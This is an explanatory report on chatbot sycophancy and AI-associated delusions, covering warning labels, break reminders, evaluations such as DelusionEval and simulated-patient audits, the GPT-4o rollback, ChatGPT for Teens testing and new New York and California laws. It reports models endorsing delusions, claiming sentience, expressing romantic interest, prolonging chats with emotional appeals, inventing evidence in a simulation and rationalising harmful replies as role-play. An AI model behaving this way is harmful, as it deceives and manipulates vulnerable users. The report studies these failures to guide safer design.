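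The trial does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. The first sycophancy label reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03. Even a reduction of 0.19 would be small, though.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may affect people by making them feel understood, a feeling the labels did not change. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them.

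### How sycophancy can mislead a rational user

Perhaps a more careful person would make better use of the warning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examined this with a simulated user who makes no errors of reasoning. In their example, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out thinking that "safe" and "dangerous" are equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

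1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, such as news stories. Because vaccines are safe, each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If they were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one gives whatever reply best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence.
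4. The user revises her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot replies with a story about a severe allergic reaction. If she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, her new belief that vaccines are dangerous is:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4)] = 0.6

After a second alarming reply, she is 69% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and after a third, 77%. Once she has received 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure. The researchers call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

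The chatbot can mislead her without lying. Suppose it reports only true evidence but always chooses the piece that best supports her opinion. When she says "dangerous", it can give an alarming reply unless both pieces point to safety, so the chance of an alarming reply is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%. When she says "safe", it gives an alarming reply only if both pieces point to danger, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. As she becomes more worried, she says "dangerous" more often and receives more alarming replies. With these numbers, once she is more than about 71% sure of the danger, most replies are alarming and her belief tends to move further from the truth.

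Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of chatbot sycophancy, from never to always sycophantic. Catastrophic spirals were very rare when the chatbot was never sycophantic. They became significantly more common when just 10% of its replies were sycophantic, and they occurred in half of the conversations when all its replies were. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

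The researchers then gave the user the equivalent of a warning. She now knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to infer how sycophantic it was from its replies. This helped a lot. For example, if she knew for certain that the chatbot always selected true evidence in her favour, the first alarming reply would raise her belief from 50% to only 57%, because she would have expected it to find something alarming in most cases anyway.

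Even so, when 10% to 50% of a chatbot's replies were sycophantic, the warned user had significantly more catastrophic spirals than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the rate fell because constant agreement was easier to detect. A chatbot that told only the truth was more likely to mislead the warned user than one that invented evidence, probably because its selective replies were harder to tell from honest ones.

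The remaining risk to any one user is small. Probability theory limits how often someone who reasons perfectly and understands how the chatbot might behave can become confident in a false belief. The warned user can reach 99% confidence in the false belief in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. But if hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, even a risk this small could affect many of them.

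The simulation is too optimistic about warnings in assuming that the user knows exactly how to discount a biased reply. Participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lowered their opinion of the chatbot without revising their conclusions. Chandra and colleagues also note that Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. However, the simulation also assumes that the user learns only from the chatbot, which makes it too pessimistic. Real users can ask a doctor or a friend, unless they have already withdrawn from other people.

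### A more specific warning

One warning did reduce a chatbot's influence. In the British trial, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, including which policy it would argue for, how it would try to persuade them and that it was supposed to hide this goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others.

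This warning may have worked because it revealed a definite purpose behind the upcoming conversation, whereas the sycophancy labels described something the chatbot "may" do. The subject matter also differed, and people may find an argument for someone else's policy easier to resist than reassurance about their own behaviour.

An equally specific warning about sycophancy would be hard to write, because a commercial chatbot usually becomes sycophantic through training, not through a secret instruction that the operator could reveal. An operator could tell users that it trained the chatbot partly on people's approval, but neither trial tested such a message. Any warning may also become less effective as people get used to it.

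### Reminders to take a break

The closest well-studied equivalent to a chatbot break reminder is the pop-up message on gambling machines and websites. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 studies and found that pop-ups changed gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation on average, a moderate effect. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, only two followed up with participants, and too few included problem gamblers to show whether pop-ups help them.

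Effects that look large in such a calculation can involve very few people. In one of the studies, a gambling website showed a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games. Players stopped at that point in 45 of 4,205 sessions, compared with 5 of 4,220 before the website introduced the message. The message made stopping nine times as common, but players kept playing in almost 99% of sessions.

Better wording helped a little. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a new version of the pop-up message, with added statements that few people played so long, that playing longer did not improve the chance of winning and that a break often helped. The share of long sessions that ended at the message rose from 0.7% to 1.4%.

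Other results are less encouraging. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* found mixed evidence for generic pop-ups, including one study that linked some messages to more gambling. *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021), a small randomised trial, found that the messages had limited effects and that the interruptions irritated most of the gamblers.

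Compulsory breaks seem to do more, at least for a few hours. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) studied 21,129 customers of Norway's state gambling company, who had to stop after an hour of continuous play and were randomly assigned breaks of different lengths. Customers stayed away for disproportionately longer after a 15-minute break than after one of 90 seconds or five minutes, but the length of the break made no apparent difference to how much they bet when they returned. In *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, a study of British online casino players, 44.9% stopped betting for the rest of the day after a compulsory 60-minute break, but the break had no effect on gambling the next day or over the following weeks.

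Reminders may also work better when people choose them. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, a randomised trial, tested full-screen reminders at intervals users chose. The reminders reduced social media use by about 29 minutes a day.

Someone who feels that a chatbot needs them may find a conversation harder to leave than a slot machine. The gambling evidence suggests that a dismissible notice every three hours would end few of the longest sessions. A compulsory pause, which would be a design change rather than a warning, might end more.

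### Referrals to a crisis line

To follow a crisis referral, a distressed person has to stop typing and contact a stranger. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine many referrals before he died. His case does not show that referrals are useless, because people who call a crisis line and recover rarely appear in lawsuits or news reports.

From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many referrals they issued, but not how many users contacted a service or whether it helped them.

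### The case for warnings

Warnings cost operators very little and take users who don't need them only a second to read, so even a weak warning may be worthwhile. If a reminder reached a million people in very long sessions and only 1% of them stopped, that would still be 10,000 people.

Warnings also respect users' choices. Bjørseth and colleagues describe the Reno model of gambling policy, which holds that people should make their own informed decisions and that protections should intrude on ordinary players as little as possible. Critics call the model libertarian and say it has failed to prevent harm. But its central idea is reasonable for competent adults, who have an interest in knowing that a chatbot tends to flatter them even if they decide to keep using it.

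Warnings are also easier to defend in court than many restrictions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of SB 1119, explains that American courts generally let states require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information to prevent confusion or deception. The committee considered the bill's notices a minimal burden. The analysis also quotes Newsom's October 2025 message vetoing a stricter bill, which he feared could lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors. He cited SB 243's notices and break reminders among the protections he had already approved.

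These are good reasons to add warnings to other protections, but not to rely on warnings alone. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that labels could change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence, creating a false sense of protection.

### Remove, guard, then warn

Safety engineers deal with hazards in a standard order. They first try to remove the hazard from the design. If they can't, they guard against it, and they warn people about whatever danger remains. A guard over a power saw's blade protects even a tired or careless worker, while a warning label only helps someone who reads it and follows it every time.

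For a chatbot, removing the hazard could mean training the model not to flatter users. A guard could be software that blocks a dangerous reply or ends a very long session. A banner warning users about sycophancy would be a lower priority than either of these.

American product liability law contains a similar idea. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, summaries of legal principles that courts often follow but don't have to. Its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) suggested that a seller could assume people would read and obey a warning, so a product was not defective if it was safe when used as the warning directed.

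The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) says that if a manufacturer could reasonably adopt a safer design that removes a risk, it can't rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. This is because a warning may not reach some users, and others may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow it. One of its examples is a worker whose foot is caught in the compactor of a rubbish truck. The truck carried a clear warning to keep hands and feet away, but the worker can still argue that its design was defective, which is a separate legal claim from failure to warn.

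These reasons apply strongly to chatbots. In the trials, people noticed and understood the messages, but most of the messages did not reduce the chatbot's influence. Someone in a manic episode may be even less able to act on a warning. But the Restatement's rule applies only if a safer design is reasonable, so a court would have to consider whether the operator could have made the chatbot less sycophantic without making it much less useful.

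## Changing how the chatbot behaves: features and test results

A safer design has to remove something harmful and keep most of what users value. Critics mainly blame six features of chatbots: sycophancy, claims of feeling or consciousness, memory, unlimited session length, emotional appeals to keep users talking, and weak responses to distress. Operators can change all six, but some changes take away much more of what users value than others do, and the evidence that they work is uneven.

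### Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot may praise the user, or it may adopt the user's view of the world. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models respond to a user with delusions and found that these two behaviours do not always go together. An early version of GPT-4o gave only mild praise and was the least warm of the five, yet it readily accepted the user's delusional claims. An operator could therefore stop a chatbot from complimenting users without stopping it from accepting their delusions, which is the more dangerous behaviour.

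*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) also found that accepting false premises was the main danger. In its simulated conversations, the longer a chatbot went along with a deluded user's premises, the less likely it was to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). When the user was distressed but not deluded, chatbots that accepted the premises were slightly more likely to direct the user to help (+0.26). A chatbot should normally believe someone who says "I have lost my job and can't sleep", but not someone who says "my neighbours are putting thoughts in my head".

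Psychiatrists already use a technique for this called non-collusive empathy, in which they acknowledge that a belief is frightening without agreeing that it is true. Aquilina and colleagues suggest training models to do the same, using examples that reward it. Chatbots would then no longer always take the user's side, though participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues rated chatbots more highly when they did.

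They might also get a colder chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both rarely confirmed delusions, but Claude was more dismissive of users' emotions, scoring 0.71 against GPT-5.5's 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.5's lower score suggests that a chatbot can reject a delusion without dismissing the person's emotions, although human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive.

### Claims of feeling or consciousness

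People with AI-associated delusions often believe something about the chatbot itself, such as that it has become conscious or loves them. A chatbot that claims to have feelings directly confirms such a belief and may make the user feel guilty about leaving. These claims often follow a user's suggestion that the chatbot is sentient, according to Nicholls and colleagues, so the chatbot appears to confirm something the user has noticed.

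Under OpenAI's rules for users younger than 18, ChatGPT should not claim to be conscious, suggest that it has personal feelings for the user or imply that it has a body, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families. An operator could apply the same rules to adults.

A chatbot that keeps denying it has feelings would mainly disappoint people who enjoy role-play, because it could not play a fictional lover convincingly. But an exception for fiction is hard to limit. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning that one Qwen model generated before its replies and found that it often justified harmful replies as role-play or metaphor. In one case, the reasoning was that the model should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within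 the story it was "alive" through the user's love. A user who no longer treats the story as fiction would miss that distinction.

### Memory and unlimited sessions

Memory and long sessions give the model more past conversation to use. The original ChatGPT could use about 3,000 words at a time, while some recent models can use more than a million tokens, or pieces of words. As material of one kind builds up, the model gives it more weight, sometimes enough to override patterns it learned in training. This helps a novelist who wants a consistent style, but it also makes the model more likely to continue a delusional story. Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without this continuity. A long session can also keep the user from sleeping or seeing other people.

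Operators could turn memory off by default, pause sessions after a set time or start a new conversation after a certain number of messages. Users would lose continuity in long projects and might have to explain a bereavement or an illness again. A pause could also interrupt someone in the middle of a crisis.

Forgetting can also make a chatbot less safe. A person who becomes a little more suspicious each day may say nothing alarming in any one session, and a chatbot without memory cannot detect the change. Keeping only a summary may not solve the problem. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation before each reply, the models became less likely to direct users to help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. That experiment involved single conversations, and researchers have hardly tested memory between sessions because most use a developer interface that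 lacks it.

### Emotional appeals to keep users talking

A chatbot may tell a departing user that it will miss them, ask one more question or offer to start another task. A lonely person may find this hard to resist, and every extra turn can reinforce a false belief. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated conversation in which GPT-4o encouraged a user's suspicions about vaccines. It then offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, followed by a fake official denial. Each offer prolonged the conversation and made the conspiracy look better documented.

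Operators can train a chatbot to accept a goodbye and to stop inviting users to keep talking, and most users would lose very little. But a follow-up question can clear up a vague request, and a person in danger may be safer if the chatbot keeps talking until they have contacted someone.

### Weak responses to distress

A chatbot may respond badly because it fails to detect distress, or because it detects distress and does nothing about it. To separate these possibilities, Aquilina and colleagues created 30 fictional users from features of 40 reported cases. A language model played each user in two versions of a 16-turn conversation. The user's distress was the same in both, but in one the user also had a delusion, such as a belief in a divine mission. The researchers ran 4,200 conversations with six models.

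When the researchers had the models rate users' distress, the models detected it almost as often in deluded users as in the others. But some models failed to act on it. At the most dangerous stage, OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in 37.2% of its replies to users who were only distressed, but in 8.3% of those to users who were also deluded. Such a model might correctly rate a user as suffering and still accept the claim that the suffering serves a spiritual purpose.

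GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies to deluded users, compared with 53–61% for OLMo and two other small models. All three small models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A redesign by the largest companies would therefore not protect people who use these models.

The researchers then tried to fix the weaker models with extra instructions. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to assist with something harmful, but only when the user was not deluded. It worked better to have the model check for delusions and write itself guidance on how to respond. The model then confirmed delusions less, but it still referred deluded users to help less often than users without delusions.

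The check was unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were not deluded, while OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages. Wrongly flagging a message does less harm than suspending an account because it changes only the reply, but the chatbot could still treat a grieving person as psychotic. *AI Psychosis* (2026), however, reports that a similar method, adjusting replies to signs of delusion in the user's language, substantially reduced the escalation.

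### Why a single message is a poor test

In the simplest safety test, researchers send a model one worrying message and grade the reply. This is easy to run, but the model has no earlier conversation to imitate. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.77 out of 3 when it received only the test message. The score rose to 1.50 after 50 turns of delusional conversation and 2.12 after 116. GPT-4o denied being conscious when it had no history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" when it had the full history.

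A test of one message also can't detect harm that appears only over many messages. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that every reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming psychotic.

The timing of referrals also matters. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often over 20 turns. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased towards the end, after the user had persisted with the delusion. GPT-4o would have looked better in a test that stopped after a few messages.

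A test that uses long conversations can still miss harm if the grader looks at each reply separately. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, tested four models on 2,160 scenarios based on 18 real cases and classified 37% of the replies as making the user's situation worse. But for context, the grading model had only a description of the scenario, not the earlier messages, so it could have missed replies that were harmful only in light of those messages.

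### Replaying delusional conversations

Researchers can test models fairly on long conversations by giving each one the same history. For the study by Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an OpenAI model. The team then gave five models none, some or all of this conversation, presenting the chatbot's replies as each model's own. They followed it with test messages, including one in which Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety without knowing which model had produced them.

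| Model | Average risk (0–3) | Average safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Some of the bad replies looked responsible. GPT-4o advised Lee to consult his doctor before stopping the medication, but it also accepted his claim that the drugs dulled his perception of the simulation and suggested that he log what he noticed without them. Claude and GPT-5.2, by contrast, responded more safely as the conversation grew longer. They often took responsibility for their earlier replies, which could make the change of direction feel less like a betrayal to the user.

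The contrast suggests that a long conversation does not inevitably make a chatbot dangerous. But the study used only one invented conversation, and the researchers collected only one reply from each model for each combination of history and message.

*DelusionEval* uses real conversations instead. Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 excerpts, covering 18 people, from the chat logs of harmed users described earlier. They gave each model an excerpt up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then moved on to the next message in the original conversation. A grading model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. It agreed with human labels about 78% of the time.

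Most excerpts contained no more than 20 messages. Adding 350 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1% in conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts. A chatbot need not discourage self-harm in every reply, so some of these may not be real failures. All the self-harm excerpts also came from only six people. The increase is still worrying because such users are likely to be in long conversations.

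The two studies' results seem to conflict for recent OpenAI models, since GPT-5.2 became safer with more conversation history and GPT-5.4 became less safe. This may be because Lee's delusion grew increasingly obvious, while the clues in real conversations are vaguer. A longer history gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, but also more material to imitate.

### Simulated patients

Replayed conversations can't show how a user would react to a better reply. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model play the user throughout. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Nine chatbots each talked to the resulting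 30 simulated users three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

The scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and rose as conversations went on. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims received less concerning replies. This supports the researchers' view that the danger often comes from ordinary supportive behaviour towards people with particular illnesses. Agreeing with someone's plans may be harmless in most conversations but dangerous if the person is manic and has stopped sleeping.

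The researchers also tested a possible safeguard by replacing the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five more turns, but only by about 0.4 points on average. Software that catches and rewrites bad replies could therefore help, but it would not make up for a model that keeps producing them.

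The simulated users were designed to provoke bad replies, so the scores do not measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated some of the exchanges agreed only moderately with one another (a correlation of 0.41). One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which funded the clinicians' ratings and makes Copilot, a chatbot that was not among the nine tested.

### Newer models compared with older ones

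The models' *DelusionEval* results can be compared directly because every model replied to the same conversations. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. For each column, the researchers chose a different set of excerpts that contained the behaviour being tested.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
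|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
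| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

The first row exaggerates the progress because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any model would look better. GPT-4o had produced most of the original replies, yet it did much better when they ran it again on these excerpts. The newer models should be compared with that second run. By this standard, OpenAI cut the endorsement of delusions from 36.7% to 1.2%.

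Progress has been uneven. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on three of the four measures, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest more often than the smaller, older Haiku 4.5. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models were generally less concerning than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests.

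### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. The rollback shows how quickly an operator can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone.

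But the rollback did not make GPT-4o safe. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original version, from a year before the update, and found that it already accepted delusions and elaborated on them.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found the new model cold and wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. In tests of the ChatGPT app itself, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

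By then, some users had formed romantic relationships with GPT-4o, and losing it distressed them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research in which users of AI companions reported significant distress when the companion's behaviour changed. In one of their 18 cases, a 35-year-old man grieved for a chatbot after the service changed, and he became aggressive towards his family and the police. An operator that removes an attachment-forming feature should therefore give notice and offer support to the people who depend on it. These cases also strengthen the argument for not releasing such a feature, since withdrawing it does more harm as more people grow attached.

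### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI applies to teenagers' accounts, not a separate model. Besides the rules on claims of feeling, OpenAI promised that the chatbot would not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. Child safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* agreed that the product needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it.

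The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August and repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. On 7 October, Common Sense Media published the results and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

Some of ChatGPT's protections worked, including its refusal of explicit sexual role-play. Its replies became about half as long, which the institute considered mostly an improvement. But it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists had judged necessary in advance, and it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that prolong a conversation, but it still encouraged users in other ways to keep chatting,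 even in crises.

The institute also tested OpenAI's alerts to parents with linked accounts. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. In the tests that ran for weeks, parent accounts received four alerts. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

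OpenAI disputed the findings, saying the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and it updated its help page to say so. Some test accounts had been linked for less time, but others had been linked for longer, so the waiting period explains only part of the result. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, which makes it hard to tell what the teen settings changed.

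OpenAI had already argued for giving teenagers access in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), which reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. This is a good reason not to exclude them, but it does not excuse missed crisis referrals. OpenAI could correct those without taking away help with schoolwork.

### The case for redesign

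The case for redesign depends on whether researchers can identify the harmful features, whether operators can remove them without destroying the product's value, and whether the changes still work in real use.

The evidence of harm is strongest for sycophancy and weak responses to distress. Experiments show that sycophancy shifts people's judgement, and simulations show that chatbots offer less help when they accept a user's delusion. The evidence against memory, long sessions, emotional appeals and claims of consciousness is more indirect, consisting mostly of plausible mechanisms and patterns in the chats of people who were already in trouble. Nobody has shown that changing any of the six features reduces delusions or suicides, and the evaluations measure what chatbots write rather than how it affects users.

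There is good evidence that operators can remove the worst behaviour from general-purpose assistants and keep them useful. GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed delusions, and people could still use it to write code or plan a holiday. The claim is much weaker for companion apps, because many users want the attachment that makes these apps risky. Improvements can also conflict. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that a more empathetic chatbot might reduce obvious harm but encourage more dependence.

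The claim that changes hold up in real use has the least support. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025 and compared the results with a test from August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. A later update could undo this improvement, also without a change of name. GPT-4o also behaved very differently in the app and the developer interface, so a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

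Operators could produce much better evidence by testing a change on a randomly chosen half of their users. They could then compare how often people in each half have very long sessions, show signs of delusion, or return after a crisis referral to say they found help. Outside researchers would need access to the results, and to the product as users experience it, to check that any improvement was real and lasted after the next update.

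## Laws that prescribe the design

An operator that voluntarily makes its chatbot safer can reverse the change in the next update, but a law can make the change compulsory. Twelve American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, considers the laws that California and New York adopted that autumn the most comprehensive so far.

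Both laws combine redesign with restriction. They specify how a chatbot must behave towards children, so an operator has to either find out which users are children or treat every user as a child.

### New York's forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. The text that lawmakers passed, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. A chatbot has one of them if, at any point in a conversation, it:

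- suggests that it is human, is alive or has emotions, even as a fictional character;
- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
- offers personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them;
- engages in flattery or sycophancy;
- asks about the user's emotions without being prompted;
- uses information about the user's health or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago;
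- deceives minors about being a machine;
- simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation;
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse;
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
- puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
- produces sexually explicit material.

An operator may provide these features only to users it has found to be adults through an acceptable method of age assurance. A user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. Although the law defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, in practice operators must treat anyone they haven't checked as a minor. They must offer more than one method of age assurance, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

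The law exempts customer service bots, systems for a business's internal use, and research or technical tools that can't respond on other topics. It has no general exemption for education. A history app that let pupils interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln would seem to break the rule against human characters.

The law's final text sets a start date of 1 January 2027 and names only the attorney general as enforcer. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, gives the same date. Other reports differ on when the law starts or who can enforce it. In June, Hoodline (2026) described a bill that allowed users to sue and would take effect 180 days after becoming law, which would have meant late April 2027. BillTrack50 also summarises an earlier version that let individuals sue.

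### California's Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. This definition probably includes general-purpose assistants. The law exempts chatbots that employers provide only to staff, or that universities provide only for education.

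Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot that children may use, an operator must write an assessment of the risks to them and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. The operator must also have a crisis protocol. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

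Children's accounts must start with push notifications off and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Memory between conversations is also off by default, although 16- and 17-year-olds may have it if the operator has effective safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If this law had applied to Adam Raine's account and OpenAI had known that he was 16, ChatGPT would have had to stop after two hours a day unless a parent had raised the limit.

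The law lists 14 behaviours that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. These include claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. Large operators must also pay for an independent audit every two years.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Almost any generative chatbot | Companion chatbots, probably including general-purpose assistants |
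| Users protected | Minors and anyone whose age is unchecked | Children, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine age |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for determining age; 1 July 2027 for the main protections; first audits due by 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child, $5,000 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one |
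| Who may sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children harmed by certain violations or their parents |

New York's attorney general can also seek damages, court orders, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. In California, families can sue over a failed crisis protocol, missing default settings or one of the 14 behaviours, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious distress. Earlier drafts summarised by CalMatters would have allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk. The final law does neither, but families can still sue under other laws.

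In California's risk assessment, psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable for "a reasonable child". An operator might therefore argue that it can ignore replies that are harmless to most children but dangerous to a child with emerging psychosis.

### What an operator would choose

In New York, an operator has three main choices. It can remove the forbidden features for everyone and skip age checks, offer the full product to adults whose age it has checked and a limited version to everyone else, or admit only adults whose age it has checked.

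A companion app would probably admit only verified adults, because a chatbot with no emotions, relationship or lasting memory of the user's life would no longer be much of a companion. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has more reason to build a limited version for minors, since it could still help with algebra or code. But the potential penalties make even a limited version risky. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors in New York, and one in a thousand flatters the user. If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, the maximum penalty would grow by $25 million a day. The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation, and a court could impose far less, but a cautious company might prefer to exclude minors.

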